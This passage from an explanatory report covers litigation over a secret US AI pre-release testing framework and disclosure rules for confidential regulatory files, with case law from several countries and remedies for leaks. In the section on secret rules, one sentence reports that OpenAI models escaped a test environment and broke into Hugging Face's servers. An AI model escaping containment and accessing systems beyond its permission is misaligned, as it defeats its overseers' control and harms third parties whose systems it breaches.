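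Four days later Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, wrote to four bodies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for six kinds of record:

- the full text of the testing framework;
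- the companies that had joined it, or that officials had invited or considered;
- the framework's legal authority;
- the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE;
- the companies that had joined GOLD EAGLE, or that officials had invited or considered;
- GOLD EAGLE's legal authority.

Protect Democracy asked for fast processing. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and the Treasury and the export-control bureau did not answer within the ten-day limit. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. According to its *Complaint* (2026), it wanted the rules for taking part in the framework and the criteria for choosing "trusted partners", who get access to a model before the public does. It said it did not want classified information, such as the benchmarks for deciding which models the framework covers.

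Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the framework appears to be unclassified, because the president's order of June 2026 called for a classified benchmarking process but not for classifying the framework, and because the government had shown the framework to private companies. It asks the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and produce the records by the end of that month.

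The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories. It still sought the framework's text and the legal authority for both programmes, but limited the rest of its request to the GOLD EAGLE terms that the government had given to AI companies and the documents identifying trusted partners.

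On 30 October ONCD answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the accompanying index, in which the government describes each record and gives its reasons for withholding it:

| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
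| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. ONCD claimed the privileges for communications with the president, for deliberation before a decision, and for legal advice. The draft order was the only record the government identified on the programmes' legal authority, and the index lists no records on the terms of GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny reported the letter on 6 November and found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

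The claim under Exemption 3 looks weakest for the framework itself. That claim relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed to encourage companies to report cyber threats. Under the Act, agencies must withhold "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that others share with the federal government. These include descriptions of software vulnerabilities and tools for blocking attacks. The framework is a set of rules that the government wrote and gave to companies, so it does not obviously fall into either category. The Act fits the vulnerability reports GOLD EAGLE receives much better, but Protect Democracy did not ask for those.

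The Act is also a poor basis for protecting files received from foreign authorities. It authorises sharing by "non-Federal entities", a term that excludes foreign governments, so it probably does not protect a vulnerability report from a foreign AI institute. When Protect Democracy sued, the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, although it continues to protect information that companies shared before any expiry.

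Exemption 1 is harder to assess from outside. The official's remark suggests that the framework was unclassified in early August, but officials are allowed to classify a record after someone requests it. The 2009 order permits this only document by document and under the direction of a senior official, so the court may want to know when and how the framework was classified. The court may also ask how the government sent 28 classified messages to AI companies, since recipients of classified information normally need security clearance.

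For the messages, the government also claims Exemption 4, arguing that it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This resembles the dispute over Lewis's request in the UK. The government can say that each name reveals part of a company's customer list. Protect Democracy can answer that the government itself decided which partners to clear, as the FSA chose which firms to visit. The Exemption 4 claim would be stronger if the government approved everyone on the lists than if it selected partners by its own criteria.

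Exemption 5 applies more clearly to the draft order than to the finished framework. The deliberative process privilege generally does not cover final policies, and a document that the government has given to companies is hard to describe as internal. The presidential communications privilege can cover final documents, but in 2013 a judge in the same district court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid. The government had circulated it across the executive branch as policy to follow, well beyond the president's close advisers.

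### Secret files and secret rules

Protect Democracy objects mainly to the rules being undisclosed. Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, companies left out cannot find out why, and nobody can check whether officials have favoured particular firms. An article that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with one of its declarations warned that a process based on White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure" of AI governance. Writing for the organisation in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) nevertheless said that advanced models should undergo rigorous tests.

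There is also a safety argument for openness. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report and two independent research groups had published their own analysis. The complaint contrasts this with the government's secrecy, which prevents outside researchers from knowing whether the official tests check for the same kind of failure. By early September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

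The government replies that disclosure could gravely damage national security and expose companies' customer lists. Governments also defend this kind of secrecy more generally, arguing that companies and foreign authorities will share less if they fear publication. Congress accepted that reasoning in the 2015 Act. When GOLD EAGLE launched, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the Act.

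That argument is persuasive for a vulnerability report or a process description, since the supplier could withhold it. It is much less persuasive for the rules of a programme, because companies that want to take part need to know them anyway. The government could redact any passage that would help an attacker, and it could publish the rules without releasing any company files.

Foreign authorities also have a reason to want the framework's text. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, pointed out that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. An AI institute abroad might therefore negotiate an exchange without knowing that US rules prevent it. Securities regulators avoid this problem by publishing IOSCO's memorandum and the list of its signatories, but they keep the files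 they exchange under it confidential.

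## Court orders, defendants' rights and legislatures

A litigant who wants a record has to convince a judge that it matters to the case, while someone using a freedom-of-information law usually does not have to give a reason. A court order is therefore harder to obtain, but it is also harder to resist because the judge weighs secrecy against someone's right to a fair hearing. In the United States, an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act does not by itself stop a court from ordering an agency to produce a document in a lawsuit. The Supreme Court also said in 1979 that there is no absolute privilege for trade secrets.

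Judges can order disclosure without making a document public. A US court may issue a protective order that lets only the parties' lawyers and experts see a trade secret, and English courts use a similar arrangement called a confidentiality ring. A judge can also black out passages, read a document privately before deciding who else should see it, or appoint a neutral lawyer, called an amicus, to study it and address the court. Anyone who breaks such an order can be punished for contempt of court. The protection may end at trial, because evidence read out in open court is generally public.

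### Ram Jethmalani: disclosure despite a tax treaty

An Indian case tested the sentence in the tax clause that lets officials reveal exchanged information in public court proceedings. A former bank employee in Liechtenstein had reportedly taken the details of about 1,400 account holders. Germany acquired the details, began tax proceedings against about 600 people and offered other countries the information about their own nationals. In March 2009, Germany sent India details of accounts at LGT Bank.

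The lawyer Ram Jethmalani and others petitioned the Supreme Court of India, complaining that the government was doing too little about untaxed money abroad and asking for the names and documents. The government replied that its tax treaty with Germany forbade disclosure, even in the Supreme Court. It added that disclosure would damage relations with a foreign state and invade the privacy of people who might have deposited their money lawfully.

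In July 2011, the Supreme Court of India held in *Ram Jethmalani & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors* that the secrecy clause in India's tax treaty with Germany did not apply to the information at issue, which concerned accounts in Liechtenstein. The clause covered only information necessary for carrying out the treaty, which dealt with taxes owed to Germany or India. The court held that this was so even if Germany had asked India to treat the information as secret under the treaty.

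The judges added that the clause would have allowed disclosure anyway. The government argued that the sentence permitting disclosure in "public court proceedings" covered only tax cases. The judges thought this would make the sentence redundant, because the clause had already allowed disclosure to courts dealing with tax. Their reading is doubtful. Showing a document to a tax court is different from revealing it at a public hearing, so the sentence has a purpose even if it applies only to tax cases.

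The court also relied on India's constitution, which lets people petition the Supreme Court to protect their fundamental rights. The judges held that this right would mean little if the state could withhold the information petitioners needed. They ruled that the government could not make or interpret a treaty in a way that departed from the constitution. Clearer drafting by Germany and India could have prevented the dispute over the clause's wording, but no drafting would have overcome the constitutional argument.

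The account holders' constitutional right to privacy also gave them some protection. The court ordered the government to hand over the documents but let it withhold the names of people still under investigation if there was no evidence against them.

That protection did not last. The information concerned 26 people, and by 2014 the tax authorities had finished investigating all of them. They had prosecuted 17 and found no evidence of tax evasion by eight, and the other had died. The government gave the court two sealed envelopes, one of them about those eight people. On 1 May 2014, in *Ram Jethmalani And Ors. vs Union Of India And Ors* (2014), the Supreme Court of India ordered the government to give both envelopes to the petitioners within three days. Its only stated reason was that the investigations were complete. Firstpost's *Black money case* criticised the order as inconsistent with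 what the court had said about privacy in 2011, and the criticism seems fair.

### Chatfield: Korea's request stays secret, but the notices fail

In a New Zealand case, a foreign tax authority kept its document secret but did not get the information it wanted. Korea's tax authority was investigating J. H. Huh, a Korean national living in New Zealand who owned several companies there. In May 2014 it asked New Zealand's tax authority, Inland Revenue, for information about 21 taxpayers under the two countries' tax treaty. Inland Revenue found everything Korea wanted on five of the taxpayers in its own files and public sources. To get more, it sent the companies' tax agent, Chatfield & Co, 15 notices requiring documents.

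Chatfield challenged the notices in May 2015 and asked to see Korea's request. Justice Ellis of the High Court did not accept that a request must be kept secret from the taxpayers it affects just because it was made under a tax treaty. She told Inland Revenue to ask whether Korea would agree to disclosure. Korea claimed confidentiality for every document, and in June 2016 the judge accepted its explanation and refused Chatfield's application.

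In *Chatfield & Co Ltd v Commissioner of Inland Revenue* (2016), the Court of Appeal of New Zealand upheld the refusal that December on the simpler ground that Chatfield had not shown the documents to be relevant to what remained of its claim. Another judge had by then struck out most of the claim, leaving only the allegation that Inland Revenue had ignored the treaty's terms.

In 2017 Chatfield expanded its claim, and Justice Wylie, who now had the case, considered the documents relevant. The judge and the parties discussed several ways of handling them:

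| Proposal | Who would see Korea's documents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Closed hearing | The judge, with only Inland Revenue's side present | The judge refused, because nobody could test Inland Revenue's arguments |
| Confidentiality undertakings | The judge and Chatfield's lawyers | Inland Revenue refused |
| Amicus | The judge and a neutral lawyer | Inland Revenue agreed but then withdrew, and Korea objected |

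The judge had warned Inland Revenue of the risk of continuing without the documents, but it continued anyway. That left the judge with statements from officials that he called "long on generalities but short on specifics". He was not satisfied that the officials had properly checked Korea's request against the treaty, and he quashed the notices.

The Court of Appeal of New Zealand agreed in March 2019, in *Commissioner of Inland Revenue v Chatfield & Co Limited*. Under the judgment, judges may inspect a document alone to decide whether it is confidential, but they should not decide the case itself on evidence that one side has never seen. The court also thought that Inland Revenue had been more secretive than it needed to be, since Chatfield already knew from the notices which documents Korea wanted, and the standard clauses in the request were harmless. It suggested that in future a taxpayer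 who challenges such a notice could receive a redacted copy of the request.

The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in August 2019. It accepted that disclosure of a foreign request could raise issues of public importance. But according to Inland Revenue's *Supreme Court application for leave to appeal dismissed* (2019), it thought the argument that judges should resolve Chatfield's concerns without the key document was unlikely to succeed. The Court of Appeal had sided with Inland Revenue on an important point, holding that officials do not have to investigate the facts behind a foreign request.

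These cases suggest that a treaty clause is most likely to hold up in court if it clearly covers the information exchanged and specifies which court proceedings it allows for. A constitutional right can still override the clause. Even when a clause keeps a document secret, the judge need not trust an authority that will not produce its evidence.

A Jersey court explained the resulting choice in a 2017 judgment that the New Zealand court quoted. Jersey judges could order disclosure of a foreign tax request without the foreign state's consent, and the state could then decide whether to drop the request. It can do so because nobody has sent any information yet, whereas Authority A has no such option once B holds the technical file.

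### When EU supervisors must open their files

EU legislation imposes professional secrecy on financial supervisors and lists the exceptions. Two of the leading cases on these rules concern Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm whose main activity was defrauding investors. About 30,000 investors had lost a total of €600 million by the time it collapsed in 2005, and two of its former executives went to prison.

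In 2012 Annett Altmann and other investors used Germany's freedom-of-information law to ask the financial regulator, BaFin, for its records on Phoenix. BaFin granted much of the request but withheld the auditors' reports and its own internal opinions. The investors challenged this in a Frankfurt court, which doubted that a fraudulent firm had any legitimate secrets to protect.

In *Altmann and Others* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that BaFin could rely on its duty of secrecy even when a firm had behaved badly. The court reasoned that secrecy protects the whole system of supervision, because firms and foreign supervisors must be able to trust that what they hand over will stay confidential.

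The directive has an exception for criminal cases, but the investors had made their request after the criminal trial. When a firm is bankrupt or a court is winding it up, another exception allows disclosure in civil or commercial proceedings if the information is necessary for them and does not concern third parties. This exception did not seem to help the investors either, because they had made a freedom-of-information request rather than brought a civil claim.

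In *Baumeister* (2018), which concerned another Phoenix investor, Ewald Baumeister, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a supervisor's file is not automatically confidential. A supervisor must judge whether information is confidential when it considers the request, not when the firm supplied the information. A business secret can therefore lose its protection while the supervisor holds it. The five-year rule for business secrets does not apply to information that is sensitive for other reasons, such as a supervisor's methods and strategy. In *Informationsblatt 2 zur DA IFG*, an internal guide that takes account of the judgment, BaFin tells staff to check each document separately as a rule.

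The judgment allows stronger protection of foreign files. Member states may choose to keep a supervisor's entire file secret. The directive also let a supervisor in one member state specify that information it sent to another could not be disclosed without its consent, and the Court accepted that this could protect more information than the general test. The rule covered exchanges within the EU, so a supervisor elsewhere would need a similar term in its own agreement, and could not be sure that a court would give it the same weight.

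Two judgments of September 2018 concerned people with a more specific need for information. In *UBS Europe*, Luxembourg's financial regulator had declared in 2010 that a company director, identified as DV, was no longer trustworthy and had to resign. It relied partly on his role in Luxalpha, a fund allegedly involved in Bernard Madoff's fraud. To defend himself, DV wanted documents the regulator had collected about Luxalpha and its depositary bank, UBS.

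DV could not use the exception for criminal cases, which covers only proceedings and penalties under national criminal law. But the Court held that supervisors must reconcile secrecy with the rights of the defence, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. According to *CJEU Case C-358/16 / Judgment* (2018), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), a national court must first check whether the withheld information is objectively connected to the accusations. If it is, the court weighs the person's need for each item against the reasons for secrecy.

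The other judgment concerned Enzo Buccioni, who had an account at an Italian bank that went into compulsory liquidation in 2012. The deposit protection fund repaid only part of his money. In 2015 he asked Italy's central bank for documents on its supervision of the failed bank, so that he could decide whether to sue both banks. The central bank refused part of the request.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that someone directly affected by a bank's liquidation can obtain confidential information even before bringing a claim. The Court's *National financial supervisory authorities may have an obligation to disclose information* (2018) describes strict conditions. Applicants must identify the subject of the proceedings they are planning, provide precise and consistent evidence that the information is plausibly relevant, and use the information only for those proceedings. The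 supervisor or court weighs their interest against secrecy before releasing each item.

In *Towards a Single Standard of Professional Secrecy for Financial Sector Supervisory Authorities*, Smits and Badenhoop (2019) see a gradual move towards openness in these four cases, but think it is too slow. They propose a single EU regulation because the secrecy rules for banking, securities and insurance differ in small ways. For example, the securities rule expressly requires the information to be necessary for the civil proceedings, while the banking rule that Buccioni relied on does not.

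For a foreign authority, the purpose of a request probably matters more than these differences in wording. An investor who simply wants to read a confidential file has a weak case, while someone defending against an accusation has a much stronger one, even if the firm that supplied the documents objects, as UBS did. The exception for civil claims applies only when the firm has failed, so it does not help a customer suing a solvent firm.

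### The firm's own copy

A secrecy law that binds the regulator may not protect the copy of the information kept by the firm it came from. An English court considered this after the FSA, the FCA's predecessor, investigated Aberdeen Asset Managers and UBS Warburg. The FSA had interviewed the firms' employees and given the firms transcripts. Real Estate Opportunities, a property investment fund, was suing both firms and wanted to read the transcripts.

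The firms refused, citing section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, whose ban on disclosure also covers anyone who obtains confidential information from the regulator. They argued that they could be prosecuted if they let the fund see the transcripts. A High Court judge nevertheless ordered them to produce redacted copies, as reported in Estates Gazette's *Court of Appeal gives judgment in AAM/UBS appeal*.

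The Court of Appeal dismissed the firms' appeal in March 2007. It held in *Real Estate Opportunities Ltd v Aberdeen Asset Managers Jersey Ltd and others* (2007) that the firms had not "obtained" this information from the FSA, because the FSA was only returning what it had learned from them. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2007), section 348 still protects material that the regulator creates and gives to a firm. *Confidentiality of FSA interview transcripts and warning notices*, an article on Mondaq, warned firms that what they tell the regulator could reach people who are suing them.

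The ruling makes sense, since a firm could otherwise hide inconvenient evidence by giving it to a regulator. It also means that a sending authority should worry most about documents the firm never had. If A adds its own assessment to the technical file, a litigant may be able to get that assessment only from A or B.

### What a memorandum adds in court

A memorandum cannot stop a judge from ordering disclosure. Under IOSCO's, B promises only to warn A and to assert any exemptions that apply.

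The warning is useful because judges may listen to others with an interest in secrecy. In Luxembourg, UBS intervened to challenge a court's disclosure order, according to EU Law Radar. In New Zealand, Justice Wylie asked for Korea's view on an amicus, although he said that view would not necessarily decide the matter. The originating firm may also be able to intervene if A passes on the warning in time.

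B can also cite the memorandum to show that disclosure would harm cooperation, as it can when answering a freedom-of-information request. English judges take such arguments seriously but do not always accept them. In 2010 the Court of Appeal released seven paragraphs of a judgment about the mistreatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The paragraphs were based on intelligence that the United States had supplied in confidence, and the UK government argued that publishing them would harm intelligence sharing. A US court had already made similar facts public, which weakened the government's case. Parliament later barred courts from ordering the disclosure of intelligence material in that type of claim.

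B's promise to argue against disclosure is less useful if A will not let B compromise. Inland Revenue defended Korea's secrecy all the way to the Supreme Court, but lost after it refused to let anyone except the judge see the documents. A and B could agree in advance that if a court insists on disclosure, B may offer a redacted copy or show the file to the other side's lawyers under confidentiality undertakings. IOSCO's clause is not that specific.

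### Why legislatures are often outside the protection

Legislatures write secrecy laws and oversee the agencies that apply them, so they seldom let those laws block their own access to agency files. The US Freedom of Information Act expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. The statutes that protect foreign records held by the SEC, the FDA and the FTC make the same exception.

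Under the FDA's rules, the chair of a congressional committee or subcommittee acting on committee business can obtain any of the agency's records, but a member of Congress who asks alone has no more rights than the public. In 1976 a federal appeals court refused to stop the FTC from giving a House subcommittee Ashland Oil's confidential estimates of its natural gas reserves, because the company had not shown that the subcommittee would make them public. If a committee publishes a firm's secrets, the firm may have no remedy, because the US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work.

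A parliament can, in practice, override a foreign court's protective order. In November 2018 a House of Commons committee learned that Ted Kramer, whose company was suing Facebook in California, was visiting London with internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. The committee ordered Kramer to hand them over and published about 250 pages the following month. The MPs were outside the Californian court's jurisdiction, and parliamentary privilege protected them in the UK.

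Under IOSCO's memorandum, a binding demand from a parliament would presumably count as a legally enforceable demand, so the regulator that received the information should warn the one that supplied it. The receiving regulator will often have no exemption to assert, but it can still ask the parliamentary committee to read the file in private or accept a summary.

EU banking law has a more formal compromise in Article 59 of the Capital Requirements Directive. Member states may let a parliamentary inquiry see confidential supervisory information if the inquiry has a precise mandate and the information is strictly necessary for it. Everyone with access must be under a duty of secrecy at least equivalent to the supervisor's. If the information came from another member state, the authority that sent it must expressly agree. Authorities elsewhere could ask for similar terms, but a memorandum between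 two agencies cannot bind a parliament.

### The injury claim

Suppose someone suing the firm over an injury wants the unpublished test results in the technical file. The firm is the obvious source, since it should have its own copy. This gives B a good argument against having to produce them, because an English court may order someone outside the lawsuit to produce documents only if that is necessary to decide the claim fairly or save costs. B's position is weaker if the firm has lost its records or is beyond the court's reach.

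If A sent the file under a memorandum and the litigant seeks it from B, B should warn A, explain to the court why the results are sensitive and ask for a protective order. The judge might let the litigant's lawyers and experts read the results but withhold the process description, unless a manufacturing fault could have caused the injury.

A statute may settle the matter without any weighing. If B were the SEC, a private litigant could not obtain protected foreign records, whereas a US court order would be enough to override the statute's protection if B were the FDA. A treaty with a closed list of recipients would exclude the litigant if B's courts applied it, unless the constitution gave the litigant a stronger right.

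B will find it harder to keep the file secret if B itself uses the test results against someone, for example to ban a product or remove a company director. The person affected can then argue that a fair hearing requires access to the evidence, and B may have to choose between disclosing the results and abandoning its case. Before sending the file, A should therefore ask whether B expects to rely on it in its own proceedings.

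## What happens when confidence is broken

If an official at authority B leaks the process description from the technical file, authority A can stop sending files and B's country can prosecute the official. The firm that supplied the information loses the most but usually has the weakest legal position, because it has no agreement with B and courts outside B's country will often refuse to hear its claim.

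| Legal basis | Who can act | Where | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | A | B's management, or a monitoring group if there is one | An explanation, better safeguards, an end to exchanges |
| Criminal law in B's country | Prosecutors | B's courts | A fine, a prison sentence or dismissal for the official |
| Law on claims against public bodies in B's country | The firm | B's courts | Compensation, if the firm can prove its loss |
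| Treaty | A's state | B's government, or a tribunal if both states accept one | Reparation, or suspension of the treaty |
| Contract between B and the firm | The firm | The court or arbitrator that the contract names | Whatever the contract provides |

### Complaints under a memorandum

If information that regulator A shared with regulator B leaks, A would normally begin by asking B what happened. Under IOSCO's memorandum, A could also complain to the monitoring group, though a single leak may not trigger the group's measures. The firm concerned can ask A to complain but has no right to insist.

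If regulator B leaks information it received from regulator A, A's strongest response is to stop sending files, which it can do on suspicion alone. But B may then stop helping A, and A could lose evidence in unrelated cases. If A depends heavily on B, it may prefer a private complaint and a promise of better security.

### Prosecuting the official

In the UK, *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 352* (2000) makes it a crime to break section 348's ban on disclosure. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine. Someone who lawfully receives information from a regulator and then uses it in breach of the disclosure regulations faces at most three months in prison. The defence depends on whether the accused had reason to suspect the information was confidential and whether they took all reasonable precautions. If B were the FCA and had received the technical file for its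 functions under the Act, prosecutors could charge the official under this section.

The Trade Secrets Act is the general US law against leaking business secrets. Its opening words, quoted in NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information*, mainly cover federal officers and employees and any information they receive through their work, which should include a file from a foreign authority. An official who breaks the law faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must also lose their job, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trade Secrets Act*.

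According to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, prosecutors must prove the official knew that a law, regulation or official agency policy prohibited the disclosure. Marking each page of the file as confidential can make this easier to prove. The manual also discourages prosecutors from using the Act against officials who released a record in a good-faith attempt to comply with the Freedom of Information Act.

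Tax leaks carry heavier penalties. In January 2024 a US court sentenced Charles Littlejohn, who had worked for a contractor to the US tax authority, to five years in prison for leaking the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people.

None of these penalties compensates the firm. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that a firm cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, so a firm seeking damages must sue under another law.

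### Aloe Vera: $52 million claimed, $4,000 awarded

US tax law does allow such claims, but a long-running case shows how little they can yield. Aloe Vera of America, a Texas company, sold aloe vera gel to a sister company, Forever Living Products Japan. It paid a commission on every gallon to Rex Maughan and Gene Yamagata, who owned the Japanese company through their holding companies. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted to know whether the two men had income it had not found. In April 1996 it proposed that it and Japan's National Tax Administration examine the businesses together under the US-Japan tax treaty.

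The proposal estimated the unreported income at about $32 million for 1991 and 1992. Rick Smith, the IRS examiner who drafted it, had first written that the amounts were unknown. Under the IRS manual, staff were supposed to say so when they could not make an estimate, but Smith's manager insisted on figures. A colleague told Smith that nobody ever took any notice of them. Smith then supplied figures without knowing whether the income existed, and wrongly stated that he had based them on gel sales.

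In January 1997 Japan charged the Japanese company about 8 billion yen, or $73 million, in extra tax, penalties and interest. That October, Japanese television and newspapers reported that the company had concealed more than 7.7 billion yen of income and that the investigation relied on US information. The reports hurt its sales until 2003. The two governments eventually agreed that the company had paid the correct price for the gel, and Japan refunded $100 million.

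In *Aloe Vera of America Incorporated, et al. v. United States of America* (2015), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona found that the Japanese tax authority had leaked information about the company's tax bill to the press. The IRS official responsible for the treaty had investigated and found no proof against the authority, and the company had itself told about 150 people and two banks about the bill. But an expert testified that the press reports used phrases by which Japanese journalists indicate an official source. The reports also contained facts that the company had not known, and the authority customarily leaked domestic cases to shame tax evaders. Thirteen current and former Japanese officials swore that they did not personally know the source, but the authority refused to let them answer questions about its own investigation.

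After the reports, and without waiting for proof, the IRS stopped sending taxpayer information to Japan. It resumed once the Japanese authority had taken steps to prevent more leaks. An internal email gave past improper disclosures as one reason for the suspension, even though the IRS had investigated six suspected leaks between 1987 and 1996 and had not concluded that Japan was responsible for any of them. The IRS made about 400,000 disclosures to Japan over the same period.

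Maughan, Yamagata and their companies sued the United States rather than Japan. Section 7431 of the US tax code lets taxpayers claim damages if an IRS employee knowingly or negligently discloses their tax information without authority.

They argued that the IRS should have sent Japan nothing, because it knew or should have known that Japanese officials leaked. This claim is the closest to the technical-file example, and it failed because they sued too late. Taxpayers must sue within two years of when they discovered a disclosure or should have discovered it. The group sued on 6 October 1999, three days before the second anniversary of the first news reports. But judges Thomas and Wallace (2012) explained in *Aloe Vera of America, Inc. v. United States* that the period ran from when the taxpayers should have known that the IRS had sent the information to Japan, not from the leak. A firm that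 knows about a transfer can therefore lose its claim against the sender before the recipient leaks anything. The appeal court did not decide whether a sender is liable for giving information to an authority that it should have known leaked.

The taxpayers had more success with their argument about the $32 million. The treaty allowed the IRS to send information "pertinent" to preventing tax evasion, and the appeal court held that information the IRS knew to be false could not be pertinent. At trial, Smith admitted that he had no basis for the figure, and the judge found the United States liable.

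The group asked for $52 million, of which $47 million was for lost business and $5 million was for the cost of fighting the Japanese tax bill. It had to prove that the false figure had caused Japan to join the examination. The judge thought that the proposal's other accusations could have been enough to persuade Japan, so the group received only the fixed sum of $1,000 for each unauthorised disclosure. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed in *Aloe Vera of America, Inc. v. United States of America* (2017), but ordered separate awards for Maughan and his wife. Damages totalled $4,000, more than 17 years after the group sued.

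The award was small partly because the claim was unusual. The taxpayers had to connect their losses to one false figure rather than to the leak. But anyone who sues the sender over a recipient's leak will face a similar difficulty, because the sender can argue that someone else caused the loss.

Settlements do not always bring money either. The investor Kenneth Griffin sued over Littlejohn's leak and dropped the case in exchange for a public apology and a promise to focus more on information security (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

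### Suing the US government over a published secret

Section 7431 covers only tax information. A company whose manufacturing secret leaked from another US agency can try the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some claims for wrongs that federal employees commit in the course of their work.

Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, a small New York company, tried this after the FDA published its secrets by mistake. The FDA approved the company's thyroid drug, Unithroid, on 21 August 2000. The next day it put confidential details of the manufacturing process on its website, including the order in which the company combined the ingredients. The company found the details in December and demanded their removal, but the last ones stayed online until 23 January 2001.

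The company claimed more than $1.3 billion. A district court dismissed the case, partly because the Tort Claims Act bars claims over decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion. The appeals court revived the main claims. Judge Rogers (2005) wrote in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* that both sides appeared to accept that the FDA had no discretion to publish trade secrets, because federal law prohibits it. The Act also bars claims for certain deliberate wrongs, such as deceit, but its list does not include misusing trade secrets or breaking a confidence.

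The ruling allowed the company to seek damages but did not decide whether it deserved any. The FDA said it had checked competitors' applications and found that none had used the secrets. The company's estimate of its loss assumed that it would share 90% of the market with one rival. That could have happened only if the FDA had not given other manufacturers more time to get approval.

If B in the technical-file example were a US agency, the government could deny responsibility for the official, because someone who sells a secret for private gain is probably not acting in the course of their work. The Act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, which might rule out a claim by a foreign firm that suffers its loss at home.

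The US Constitution offers another possible claim, because the government must pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave the Environmental Protection Agency when it registered its pesticides. Whether the agency would owe compensation for disclosing the data depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted it:

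- Until October 1972 the law did not promise to keep such data secret, so disclosure would not be a taking.
- From then until September 1978 companies could designate data as trade secrets, and the law guaranteed confidentiality. Disclosure could be a taking.
- After that the law allowed disclosure, and a company that submitted data in return for a registration accepted those terms.

Monsanto could not rely on the Trade Secrets Act for the earliest period, because the Court held that the Act punishes officials for unauthorised disclosures but does not guarantee confidentiality to the company that supplied the data. A company therefore needs an explicit promise of confidentiality. Regulator B's promise in a memorandum might not be enough, because B makes it to regulator A rather than to the company, and the memorandum is non-binding.

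Even a company with a valid claim under *Monsanto* may not be able to keep its secret. The lower court had ordered the agency not to use or disclose the data under the new rules. The Supreme Court held that the order was a mistake, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards.

The Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* (2026) explains that a taking must also result from an act the government authorised. A leak by an official who broke the rules would probably not qualify, so a takings claim is better suited to a deliberate policy of disclosure.

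The paper discusses a case in which the drug company Vanda accused the FDA of revealing its secrets to makers of generic drugs. A court dismissed Vanda's claim that submitting a drug application had created a contract to keep the contents confidential. In January 2025 Vanda also lost its takings claim. The FDA itself had proposed some of the specifications, and Vanda had published the rest of the information in a patent application. Vanda's appeal was still pending in November 2026.

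### What a state can demand under a treaty

If B's state is responsible for a leak that breaches a treaty, it owes reparation to A's state. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as an apology. Published information cannot be made secret again, so A's state would have to seek compensation or an apology.

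A's state can also claim for the firm's loss, but normally only if the firm has that state's nationality and has already tried the courts in B's country. A foreign company that gave its file to A may therefore have to ask its own government for help, even if that government has no treaty with B's state. No government has to take up such a claim.

A serious breach can also justify ending or suspending the treaty if it counts as a "material breach" under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. One leaked file might not qualify. Treaty partners can avoid disputes over what counts as material by agreeing on their own rule. For example, under the 2014 agreement by which tax authorities automatically exchange details of foreigners' bank accounts, an authority may suspend exchange immediately if its partner seriously breaches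 the confidentiality rules.

### Bulgaria loses access to its partners' data

Tax authorities took that step against Bulgaria in 2019. On 15 July its National Revenue Agency discovered that hackers had broken into 3% of its databases. The leak exposed data on about 4 million living and 1.1 million dead Bulgarians, according to agency figures reported by Tax Notes. It also exposed bank account information that other countries had sent to Bulgaria.

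The Global Forum, an international body that checks whether tax authorities protect exchanged data, suspended exchanges to Bulgaria as soon as it learned of the breach, and it sent in security experts. According to the OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (30 August 2019), other countries did not have to resume automatic transfers until Bulgaria had fixed the problems and passed a review. Bulgaria cooperated and significantly improved the revenue agency's security.

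Individual countries also had to act under their own law. The Swiss government approved a suspension on 20 September and withheld the 2018 account data it was due to send at the end of that month, according to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *Switzerland suspends AEOI with Bulgaria* (2019).

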